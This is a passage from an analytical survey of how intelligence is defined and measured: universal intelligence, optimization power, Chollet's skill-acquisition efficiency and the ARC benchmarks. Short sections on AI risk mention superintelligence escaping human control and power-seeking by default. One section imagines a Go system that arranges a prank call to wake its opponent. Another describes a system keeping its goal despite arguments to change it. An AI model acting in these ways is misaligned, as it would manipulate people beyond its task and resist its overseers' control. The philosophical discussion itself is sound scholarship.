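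Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a machine, so the complaint about vagueness reduces to the problem of choosing the machine. The galaxy example is weaker than it looks, because a short program can produce something vast and intricate. Dominitz and Manski also ask why scientists should choose a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence. That is a fair question about Occam's razor in general, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits.

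Their point about likelihood is harder to answer. The weights can't all be equal, but that doesn't determine how quickly they should fall as complexity increases or which environments should count as simple. Goldblum and colleagues' evidence that real data compress well supports a general preference for simplicity, but it doesn't favor one sensible machine over another.

Hibbard has a different doubt, about whether an intelligence test should give more weight to short programs. Preferring short programs makes sense when a scientist is looking for one that explains some data, because the programs are possible answers. In an intelligence test the programs are the questions, and longer ones tend to be harder, so perhaps they should count for more.

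Giving every environment equal weight doesn't work either. Hibbard proves a version of the no free lunch theorem for environments with a limited number of internal states, none of which occurs twice. If all such environments of the same size count equally, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. For example, a person and a thermostat would both score 1/2 if the only rewards were 0 and 1.

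*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that complexity is a property of whatever interprets a description, not of the thing described. The length of a description depends on the vocabulary. In a language with one word for "walk to the nearest shop and buy milk", the description of that plan is as short as "stop". Bennett proves that if the vocabulary had a separate word for every possible fact, every behavior would have a one-word description, so all behaviors would be equally simple.

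He then has to explain why simple theories tend to work. He argues that rules apply to new cases because they allow many possible outcomes, a property he calls "weakness". Natural selection and human designers both favor versatility, so they produce languages in which weak rules are also short. In earlier experiments he cites, choosing weak rules over short ones improved the rate of successful generalization by 110 to 500 percent.

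Bennett is right that complexity requires an interpreter, but some interpreters are better than others. No real computer has a separate instruction for every possible fact, and the invariance theorem limits how much any two universal machines can differ in the complexity they assign. His proof that weakness is the best guide assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He defends this assumption as reflecting the environment's impartiality, but equal likelihood is also a weighting, and which tasks he counts depends on the vocabulary.

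### Looking for a natural machine

Legg and Hutter suggest excluding rigged machines by limiting the number of states and symbols a machine can have. They expect that switching between simple machines would then make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example of what such a limit could exclude. A natural machine very probably has no short program for the results of a million coin flips, so its chance of producing that string from random input is about 1 in 2^1,000,000. A rigged machine could have the string built in and print it whenever the input starts with 0, so the string would have a probability of at least 1/2. The rigged machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the natural one, while the natural machine needs the whole string to imitate the rigged one.

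Leike and Hutter's calculations suggest that rejecting every machine that is hard to imitate could still let some bad machines pass. The machine with odds of 100 to 1 needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the original. For the original to imitate this machine, the translator has to include the rule that the machine enforces, but a rule like "do nothing" is very short. Leike and Hutter also object that measuring the translators requires choosing a trusted machine, which brings back the original problem.

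Müller tried to avoid relying on a trusted machine by using universal machines to assess one another. After reading a random digit, a machine behaves like some machine, possibly a different one. Reading more digits produces a random walk from machine to machine, which Müller restricts to universal ones. He hoped that, in the long run, the walk would spend a fixed share of its time at each machine. Those shares could then serve as natural weights, and rigged machines would get very little weight because other machines rarely imitate them.

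He proved that no such shares exist for the set of all machines. Some machines, like computer viruses, almost always lead to slightly altered copies of themselves, and the walk can follow these copies forever.

Müller also gives a reason to expect other attempts to fail. One can relabel all the strings that machines produce so that a complicated string gets the label of a simple one. The relabeled machines are just as good mathematically, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original labels. The random walk works for some restricted sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set.

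Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that any such average gives the same predictions as some single universal machine, so the choice becomes how much weight to give each machine.

Young also shows that data can correct a poor choice when the task is prediction. Suppose the machine that generates the data has a weight of 1/1,024 in the predictor's average. The predictor then loses at most 10 bits of accuracy in total compared with someone who knew the right machine from the start. Over 1,000 separate sequences, that is an average of at most 0.01 bits per sequence. But an intelligence score weights environments before any data arrive, so this result doesn't determine which machine the score should use.

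Another option is to choose a machine openly and accept that the score depends on it. Hibbard suggests an ordinary programming language that works with numbers, with limits on program length so that no single environment dominates. Numbers make it easier to recognize that two situations are similar, and most of what we know about the physical world involves numbers. He acknowledges that this choice favors environments that resemble our world.

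Researchers could agree on such a language, much as they agreed on the meter, and everyone could then check a score. But a different language could still rank two agents in the opposite order, whereas converting meters to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

### Rankings that survive a change of machine

*Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers who study Kolmogorov complexity usually handle this problem by proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine. No ranking of agents that behave differently holds for every universal machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes another way to compare agents, expresses doubt that anyone will prove much about the score itself without relying on the particular choices made in defining it.

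A more modest approach is to ask how much the machine can change before a ranking reverses. Suppose each machine can imitate the other with a translator of at most *c* bits, so that no weight changes by more than a factor of 2^*c*. Let *P* be the total of agent A's weighted leads over agent B in the environments where A is ahead, and let *N* be the total of B's leads where B is ahead. At worst, the new machine divides *P* by 2^*c* and multiplies *N* by 2^*c*. Agent A therefore stays ahead if

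*P* > 4^*c* × *N*.

In the toy example, *P* is about 177,000 times *N* on the original machine. Since 4^8 is 65,536 and 4^9 is 262,144, the learner keeps its lead on every machine within 8 bits of the original. The machine that reversed the order changed one program's length by 19 bits.

This makes some rankings more secure than others, which the phrase "entirely subjective" obscures. The guarantee is weak in practice, though, because translators between real programming languages can be thousands of bits long, and *P* would then have to be impossibly large compared with *N*. But that is the worst case, in which every change in weight counts against the same agent. Repeating Legg and Veness's experiment in several ordinary languages would better show whether sensible choices produce different rankings. If the same agents kept ranking highest, it would matter much less that no machine is uniquely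 correct.

### Arbitrary weights and human interests

Depending on a reference machine is different from depending on human interests. Two people who disagree about whether playing chess or making coffee matters more can still apply the formula on the same machine and get the same score. The weight a machine gives to different tasks also need not match the importance we give them, as with the machine that rewards doing nothing.

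The critics are therefore right that no known neutral rule determines how much each task should count. Leike and Hutter's results support this better than a survey of existing definitions could. But it doesn't follow that "general" can only mean "like us", because the weights given to tasks can be arbitrary without being modelled on humans.

Weights based on people's goals might make the definition less arbitrary, though they would also make it less universal. Someone who thinks medicine should count for more than chess can give reasons, and other people can dispute them. The best reason for preferring one sensible machine to another is probably Hibbard's, that its simple environments resemble the world we live in.

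## Intelligence as the power to steer outcomes

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often define intelligence as an agent's power to steer the world toward outcomes it prefers. These definitions measure how unlikely an equally good result would have been by chance, whereas universal intelligence adds up the rewards an environment provides.

### Counting outcomes

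Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed the best-known version in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. One ranks every possible outcome by the agent's own preferences and finds the fraction *p* that are at least as good as the outcome the agent reached. The agent's *optimization power*, in bits, is

−log₂ *p*.

If one in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the agent achieved, the agent has 10 bits of optimization power. If one in a million is, it has about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good.

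Suppose someone wants seven books in alphabetical order and ranks the 5,040 possible orders by how many pairs of books are the wrong way round. Perfect order is one outcome in 5,040, or about 12.3 bits. If two neighboring books are then swapped, one pair is wrong. Seven of the 5,040 orders are that good or better, which is one in 720, or about 9.5 bits.

The maximum score on this task is 12.3 bits, so a superintelligence would score the same as a careful child. On harder tasks, scores can go far above human results because the scale isn't defined by human performance.

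The score depends on whose preferences are used. For someone who wanted reverse alphabetical order, the perfectly sorted shelf would score 0 bits. The score also depends on the *measure* over outcomes, meaning how much each outcome counts. If the shop delivers the books already sorted half the time, finding them sorted scores only about 1 bit.

When outcomes are continuous, there is no obvious way to count them. Suppose an agent wants the largest square it can cut from a sheet one meter wide, and gets one with sides of 90 centimeters. If all side lengths count equally, 10 percent of outcomes are at least as good, which gives 3.3 bits. If all areas count equally, 19 percent of outcomes are at least as good, which gives 2.4 bits.

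One possible baseline is the probability each outcome would have if the agent did nothing or took some default action. With this baseline, an agent that wants the sun to rise gets no credit when it does. The baseline is less arbitrary than counting all outcomes equally, because it is a prediction that others can check. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes a baseline of this kind in its comparison of several proposals, and *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) similarly looks at how much a system raises the probability of futures that would otherwise be rare. But someone still has to choose the default, and doing nothing can be a drastic choice, as it is for a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

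A commenter on Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, raised a different problem. Suppose the task is to write 10 million binary digits with no two neighbors different. Only two strings qualify, all 0s and all 1s, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Writing 10 million digits that play as a pleasant song scores fewer bits because many more strings qualify. Yet writing the song is much harder than writing the uniform string, which takes only a few lines of code.

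Yudkowsky replied that the first task really would be harder for someone who could only try strings at random and hear whether each one passed. It seems easy to us because we see the pattern at once. His reply is consistent, but it means that optimization power measures how rare a success is, which can be very different from how much intelligence is needed to achieve it.

### Efficiency and range

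Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the raw number of bits of optimization power. He included "cross-domain" to deal with chess programs, which optimize in only one domain, and "efficient" to deal with evolution, which needs vast amounts of time.

Deep Blue could steer a chessboard into winning positions that hardly any person could reach, but only through legal moves. If the rules had allowed it, Kasparov could have won by knocking the computer off the table. That would have taken very little optimization, and Deep Blue could not have predicted or resisted it. *General intelligence*, an online reference article, gives a similar example about AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A more general system might learn that its opponent needed sleep and that ringing phones wake people, and arrange a prank call the night before the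 match. AlphaGo couldn't consider this because it could plan only within the game. A program's score in one domain therefore doesn't show how much it could influence the world outside that domain.

Evolution has the opposite weakness. It produced bees, beavers and human brains, so it works across many domains, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of trials. Yudkowsky thinks human engineers with the same time and number of trials would have produced far better designs. A measure that accounted for resources would rank evolution well below them.

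In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then director of MIRI, adopted this idea in *What is Intelligence?*, describing intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used". He admitted that this was still vague and suggested making it more precise by averaging over a standard set of preferences and environments, weighted toward those that matter to us. Doing science would count for more than painting abstract art, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole. This is sensible, but it brings back the human choice of weights that the critics object to.

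Dividing by resources is also a problem. An agent that can only try outcomes at random needs about 1,024 tries for a 10-bit result and about a million for a 20-bit result, so its bits per try fall by a factor of 512 although its method is the same. The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources made little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed that it was "handwaving". He said that if one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion steps of computation and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the second is probably much better designed, although the ratios are equal.

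He conceded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Such an ordering can rank people above evolution, but it can't rank a slow agent that eventually does very well against a fast one that does fairly well unless someone decides how much time matters.

### Counting policies

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed a more formal measure, which counts *policies* where Yudkowsky counted outcomes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what has happened so far. For an agent *G* with utility function *U*, the score is

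*g*(*G* | *U*) = −log₂ Pr[*U*(π) ≥ *U*(*G*)].

Here π is a policy drawn at random, and *U*(π) is the expected utility if π controlled the agent's actions. The score is high if a random policy would be very unlikely to do as well as the agent.

For example, suppose a red or green light comes on at random in each of ten rounds, and a player earns $1 for pressing the button of the same color. A player who follows one rule throughout, based only on the current light, has four possible policies: match the light, press the opposite color, always press red, or always press green. If the four are equally likely, matching scores 2 bits because only one of the four, matching itself, does at least as well. Always pressing red scores about 0.4 bits because three of the four do at least as well. Pressing the opposite color scores 0 because all four do at least as well.

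This measure handles luck better than counting outcomes does. A player who always presses red might happen to see ten red lights and win $10. Pressing buttons at random would win that much only once in 1,024 games, so counting outcomes would credit the lucky player with 10 bits. Kosoy's measure still gives 0.4 bits, because it uses expected winnings. However, calculating it requires knowing what the player would have done if the lights had been different.

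The score depends heavily on which policies are counted. If players could use a different rule in each round, there would be 4^10 policies, or about a million, and matching the light every time would score 20 bits instead of 2. The score also depends on a prior, the probabilities one assigns to different environments before seeing any evidence. Someone who was sure that the machine rewarded the opposite color would give the matching player 0 bits.

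### The rich fool and the poor genius

When Yudkowsky first described optimization power, Hanson commented that it wasn't clear what distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals.

Suppose a rich fool inherits $10 million and still has it a year later, while a poor genius turns $100 into $50,000. Both want as much money as possible. If one person in 1,024 has at least $10 million and half of all people have at least $50,000, counting outcomes gives the fool 10 bits and the genius 1. Kosoy's measure instead compares each person's policy with other policies from the same starting point. Perhaps half of those policies would have kept the inheritance, but only one in 4,096 could be expected to turn $100 into at least $50,000. The fool then scores 1 bit and the genius 12.

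*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) draws a similar distinction between an AI's intelligence and its "affordances", the range of actions open to it. A very intelligent system might have few affordances, for example if it could only answer yes or no.

Kosoy's measure still depends partly on an agent's circumstances. A genius locked in an empty cell, with no way to affect anything outside, scores 0 because every policy does equally badly. To compare two agents fairly, one has to put them in the same position or range of positions, and decide whether a faster computer counts as part of a program's intelligence or as a resource, like wealth.

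### Whether a rock has goals

A rock rolling downhill reliably ends up at the bottom. If the rock's goal were to get as low as possible, it would seem to have considerable optimization power.

Yudkowsky's answer is to call something an optimizer only if doing so helps us predict it. If we know what a chess player wants and how good the player is, we can predict who will win without predicting the moves. Gravity already explains everything about a falling rock that a supposed goal would. Google DeepMind (2022) described another test, which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A chess player would play differently if the rules rewarded losing, but a rock would fall the same way whatever effect its fall had.

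To exclude the rock, Kosoy subtracts the complexity of the goal from the score. An object that could move or stay put in each of 20 rounds, and always stays put, perfectly achieves the goal "never move". If all 2^20 sequences of actions are equally likely, it scores 20 bits, and subtracting a few bits for such a simple goal still leaves it looking like a capable agent. But if simple policies are more likely, "always stay put" might have a probability of 1/8, so the object would score only 3 bits, and subtracting the complexity of the goal would leave little or nothing. The subtraction therefore excludes the rock only if simple policies are also given higher probability.

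Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a later version that doesn't require anyone to know the agent's goal in advance. It searches all computable utility functions and reference machines for the combination that makes the agent's behavior look most successful without being too contrived. A "goal" of "do exactly what this table does" would score nothing, because describing it would take as many bits as describing the behavior.

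AIXI's score on this measure is infinite. A computable agent's score is at most about the length in bits of the shortest program for its behavior. Doing nothing gets a low score here because its program is so short, whereas Leike and Hutter's machine, with its threat of "hell" for any activity, could make doing nothing look like a brilliant strategy.

Changing the reference machine can change any agent's score by at most a fixed number of bits. This improves on universal intelligence, where the choice of machine can move an agent from almost the lowest score to almost the highest. If the limit is 1,000 bits, changing the machine can't reverse the order of two agents whose scores differ by more than 2,000. It could still reverse the order of two simple programs, and nobody can compute the scores in general.

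A reply to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that the limit on short programs might also give some very capable agents low scores, because explicit optimization algorithms can be simple. The short program for perfect chess mentioned earlier is one example. An earlier version of Kosoy's measure also counted computing time and memory, which would give such a program a higher score because any short program that played as well would need an enormous number of steps.

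Kosoy accepts that "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock", but hopes that the goals we can ascribe to a highly capable agent are nearly unique. The first precise version of this conjecture is false, and other versions remain open.

### Agency and frames of reference

These measures all assume that one can tell what the agent is and what it wants. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that this always requires choices, which together they call a "reference frame". The term is also used in physics, where whether a train passenger is moving depends on what one measures the motion against.

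They start from four conditions for agency. A system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behavior to pursue that goal. They then argue that each condition depends on something an observer has to supply.

Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes and effects one includes in a model of it. The physicist Niels Bohr described how a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The hardest part is identifying the system's goal, because any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A goal of total indifference fits every behavior, because it makes every action equally good.

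Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so its output changes with its input. But it always gives the same response to the same temperature, so one could also say that it never changes.

Abel and colleagues make a good case that "is this an agent?" has no answer until someone settles these points. They also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary, which they support with a philosophical argument but no formal definition of a frame or proof. Two frames can both be possible without being equally good. A map of the solar system centered on a teapot is possible, but it makes the planets' orbits needlessly complicated. Yudkowsky's test of predictive usefulness and Kosoy's penalty for contrived goals are both ways of choosing a frame. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as one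 possible principle, but leave open which principles are defensible.

They also leave open whether intelligence requires agency, so their argument doesn't directly show that intelligence depends on a frame. It does apply to any definition based on how well an agent achieves its own goals. An observer who draws the agent's boundary around Kasparov and his coaches is measuring a different agent than an observer who draws it around Kasparov alone. Observers who agree on a boundary, a goal and a baseline can still calculate the same number.

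### Whether the case for AI risk uses one word for two things

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a shift in the meaning of "intelligence" undermines a well-known argument about AI. (This is not the Müller who studied reference machines.) Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI could realistically arrive, and people would not be able to control it.
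2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

The second premise is known as the orthogonality thesis. For example, it implies that a brilliant machine could care about nothing except making paperclips.

Müller and Cannon say that the first premise needs *general* intelligence, while the second needs only *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. The conclusion follows only if both premises use "intelligence" in the same sense, and in that case at least one of them is false. They reason that a machine able to escape human control would have to look beyond the task it was given, and they suggest that such a machine could also reflect on whether its goals were worth pursuing.

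Defenders reply that one sense of "intelligence", the power to achieve goals across many domains, is enough for both premises. A machine much better than people at achieving its goals in the real world would be hard for them to control, whether or not it had the wisdom to question those goals.

The Go example shows how a system could look beyond its task without changing its goal. A machine that considered its opponent's sleep would be taking telephones and human biology into account as well as the board, still in order to win at Go. It might even consider giving up Go for something more worthwhile. But if it judged that option by its present goal, it would reject it, since giving up Go is a poor way to win. A system could understand an argument for changing its goal without being moved by it, just as a person who loses an argument about eating meat may go on eating it.

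This reply answers the charge that the argument must use "intelligence" in two senses, but it doesn't show that either premise is true. The second premise says only that a powerful agent with strange goals is possible, and nobody can infer from this which goals a particular training method will produce. Some philosophers think that any sufficiently rational being would recognize certain moral truths and act on them. If they are right, the second premise fails for the most capable agents, even if "intelligence" means the power to achieve goals.

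*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines a related part of the argument by analyzing what an agent with randomly chosen preferences would do, which doesn't require a definition of intelligence. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another gives a choice of three different outcomes. If each of the four is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, it will choose the second door three times out of four. The paper proves a more general result, with power defined as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over outcomes. It also shows that the tendency to choose power can fail under a different definition of power. Developers don't choose a system's preferences at random, though, so a result like this is only weak evidence of how any particular system will behave.

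The first premise requires power across many domains, because a chess program can be far better than people at chess and still be easy to switch off. Müller and Cannon agree that AI with merely instrumental intelligence could cause "very significant damage" through bad design or misuse, but they deny that this would be due to superintelligence. If a machine could learn about people, computers and money as readily as about Go, and plan across all of them, it would be hard to see why having only instrumental intelligence should limit the damage.

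## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Universal intelligence and optimization power both measure what an agent achieves, regardless of how it acquired its abilities. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires them. He argues that skill at a fixed task is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce as much of it as they like, either by writing the solution into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top players after practicing for the equivalent of 45,000 years. But it could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, weaker players found strategies that reliably beat it.

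### Priors, experience and difficulty

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The scope is the set of tasks that count and the value of each. Efficiency depends on the knowledge the system started with, how much experience it had while learning, and how much the final test differs from that experience.

The formula distinguishes the system that learns a task from the program that performs it. During training, the system sees examples of the task, gets feedback and writes a program for doing it. The final version of the program then runs in new situations without further help, and its average score is the skill. With a neural network, the learning system is the training procedure, which produces the trained network as its program.

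The other quantities are fractions of the *solution*, meaning the shortest program that does the task well enough. *Priors* are the fraction that the system contains before training. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts.

*Experience* is the relevant new information in the training data, and it depends on the learner. If one system absorbs everything it needs from ten rounds of a lesson, further rounds add nothing to its experience, but all 100 rounds count for a slower system that needs them.

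*Generalization difficulty* is the fraction of the solution that is still missing given the starting system and the shortest program that gets every training example right. That program can leave out something the learner needs later. For example, a task might be to label points on a line as true or false. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the rule "true if above zero" fits both. The test point is −0.1, and its correct label is true. The short rule gets this wrong, while a longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

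For each task, the formula calculates

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

It averages this over the possible courses of training, with failures counting as zero, and then over all the tasks in the scope.

Suppose two programs learn the same board game and end up equally good at it. Each starts with a fifth of the solution, so the priors are 0.2. For both programs, the generalization difficulty is 0.5, and the skill reached and the value of the game are each 1. Program A learns each lesson the first time, so its experience adds up to 0.8. Program B has to repeat the lessons many times, so its experience adds up to 3.8. A scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5, and B scores 0.5/(0.2 + 3.8), or 0.125. On this task, A is four times as intelligent as B.

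Like Legg and Hutter's formula, this one relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly and the result depends on the choice of reference machine. That choice matters less here in one respect, because program lengths enter the formula as ratios instead of exponents, and a change of 100 bits makes little difference when the solution is 100,000 bits long. But experience is a sum with one term for every step of training, so small changes could add up over millions of steps.

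Under this definition, a system that already contains the whole solution to a task scores zero on it, because the task poses no generalization difficulty. Chollet accepts this because he regards skill as a product of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. But this means the score doesn't measure how much a system can do. A machine that started out with every skill in the scope would score zero, even if it far outperformed people at all of them and so met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

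In a dialogue about the definition in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker similarly doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. This seems about right, since people call a quick learner intelligent, but they say the same of an old judge who has stopped learning but decides cases well.

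### Why the scope is human

Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". He chooses tasks that matter to people, mainly because he says they are the only scope that researchers can currently approach and assess meaningfully. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place every possible agent on one absolute scale.

He compares human intelligence, which he considers general only "in a limited sense", to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to do well at swimming and sit-ups, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. Human bodies evolved on the African savanna but can do far more than their evolution required, such as climbing Everest and playing basketball. Their abilities are still far from unlimited, and even the fittest person alive could not survive on the surface of Venus.

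Minds have a similar pattern of strengths and limits. People can learn algebra and the piano, but they do badly at puzzles in four dimensions and at multiplying ten-digit numbers in their heads. The traveling salesman problem is one example. People shown a map with a few cities can find nearly the shortest round trip by eye. When researchers asked for the longest trip instead, in an experiment that Chollet cites, people did worse than a rule that always goes to the farthest remaining city. The two problems are mathematically similar, but only the first resembles finding one's way around.

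This is better evidence of human limits than the no free lunch theorem, because the tasks are ones that somebody might want done. It also fits a view of generality as a matter of degree. For Chollet, a system could be more intelligent than people by learning human tasks more efficiently or by having a wider scope. He sees no reason to think that human efficiency is the maximum. So he agrees with the critics that "general" needs a stated list of tasks, but disagrees that nothing could be far more intelligent than people.

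His practical reason for choosing human tasks depends on what researchers can test, so it could change as they find ways to test other things. His rule that two systems are comparable only on tasks both can learn is a more lasting restriction. If a machine could learn things that no person can, a comparison with people would leave those things out.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

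Wang also defines intelligence in terms of learning, but without mentioning human tasks, as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A mechanic who has to get an unfamiliar car running in half an hour without a manual works under these conditions. A program that sorts lists does not, because its instructions cover every input it will receive, and neither does AIXI, because it has unlimited computing power.

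Wang's definition differs from Chollet's formula mainly in including resources. The formula accounts only for information, although Chollet lists computing, time, energy and risk as factors that could be added. A program that learned a game from ten examples after a century of calculation could therefore get an excellent score on the formula, while Wang would ask how well it worked under a deadline.

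Wang's definition applies equally well to animals, people and machines, and it explains why reasoning so often involves guesswork. It is much less useful for ranking them. Wang thinks that intelligence comes in degrees and that a definition should help determine the degree, but his contains no measure. An ant and a physicist both meet it, because both adapt with too little knowledge and time.

### The ARC tests

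Chollet's paper introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows a few pairs of colored grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule, then apply it to a new grid and draw the result exactly. In one puzzle, the rule is to move a red shape toward a blue one until they touch. The puzzles avoid words and school knowledge and rely on ideas that infants seem to have about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

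*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how the series developed. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the original but needs several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the original. Trials with more than 400 untrained volunteers confirmed that people can solve every puzzle.

Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. In early December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Much smaller systems have improved too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in ARC Prize's yearly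 competition, which allows only programs that run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24 to 91 percent in a year.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid, has a few buttons, and gets no instructions, not even on how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. If people typically finish a level in 10 actions, a program that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25 percent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent.

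Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is based on this selection, so it doesn't mean that a typical person could finish them all.

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 percent. The September results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores come from Mowshowitz, with the figure for Claude Fable 5.2 taken from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

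| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for these settings using an earlier model. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings available to every customer but not software made for the test.

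That seems a sensible place to draw the line. Software made for the test can make a model look more general than it is. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without it. Ordinary memory is different, because a person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play worse. The adapted score is therefore probably the better guide to what the model can do.

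### What a near-perfect score shows

An ARC score measures skill, which is only one part of Chollet's formula. The test is supposed to control for the other parts by using new puzzles that need little knowledge, but this seems to have failed for the first two versions. The foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct number for each color in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or named the test. Developers can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. A score of 95.8 percent could therefore come from very efficient learning, very extensive practice, or both, which Chollet's definition treats quite differently.

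Some weaker systems illustrate the difference. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that programmers had written by hand. CompressARC, a small neural network that ARC Prize honored in 2025, solved between 20 and 34 percent with no training before it saw each puzzle. The scores are similar, though they come from different sets of puzzles. Chollet's formula would probably rate CompressARC much higher because it started with much less built-in knowledge.

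ARC-AGI-3 fits the definition more closely because the number of actions is a measure of experience. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. The results are strong evidence that the model learns unfamiliar games efficiently once it starts playing.

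The test measures less of what happens before the first move, since it counts neither the model's training nor the human player's childhood as experience. It also doesn't count thinking between moves. GPT-6 Astra's run in the standard setup cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 each, while the human volunteers received about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. A definition like Wang's would have to take these costs into account, although the price of computing tends to fall.

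It is still unclear whether skill at these games predicts any other ability. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it with the old hope that chess programs would lead to general reasoning. ARC Prize now says that Astra has passed human parity in action efficiency but does not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry's claims, agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the system impressive and says the key question is how robust its abilities are. *PotARCin* (2026) raises the related question of whether a model that produces the right grid for one of the original puzzles has learned the rule well enough to use it on closely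 related problems.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This standard stays fixed, although releasing a new test as machines master the last could look like moving the goalposts. Legg and Hutter recommend keeping a definition and improving its tests, with randomness as their example. But no finite series of tests can cover every human skill, so until ARC Prize says which results would be enough, nobody can know whether a system has met the definition.

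### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't do. The researchers propose to measure SAI by how fast a system learns new skills. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs, but object to his use of people as the benchmark.

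They say a definition must be consistent and feasible, and must come with a clear way to measure progress. They argue that a list of skills can never be complete, but that the speed of learning can be measured.

SAI avoids the charge of inconsistency because it doesn't claim to be general, but this is mostly a change of name. The first half of its definition still uses human abilities to choose the tasks and human performance to set the standard, despite the objection to Chollet's benchmark.

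They have a better case on feasibility. An SAI doesn't have to be good at everything at once. It might learn to predict protein structures or fold laundry as needed, so the tasks wouldn't compete for the same limited capacity. But the second half of the definition is unclear about how many useful tasks a system must be able to learn. If one is enough, the requirement is trivial, since a pocket calculator already does useful sums faster than anyone can. If the system must be able to learn all of them, the definition may be impossible to meet, because some useful tasks, such as predicting next year's weather day by day, may be beyond any machine.

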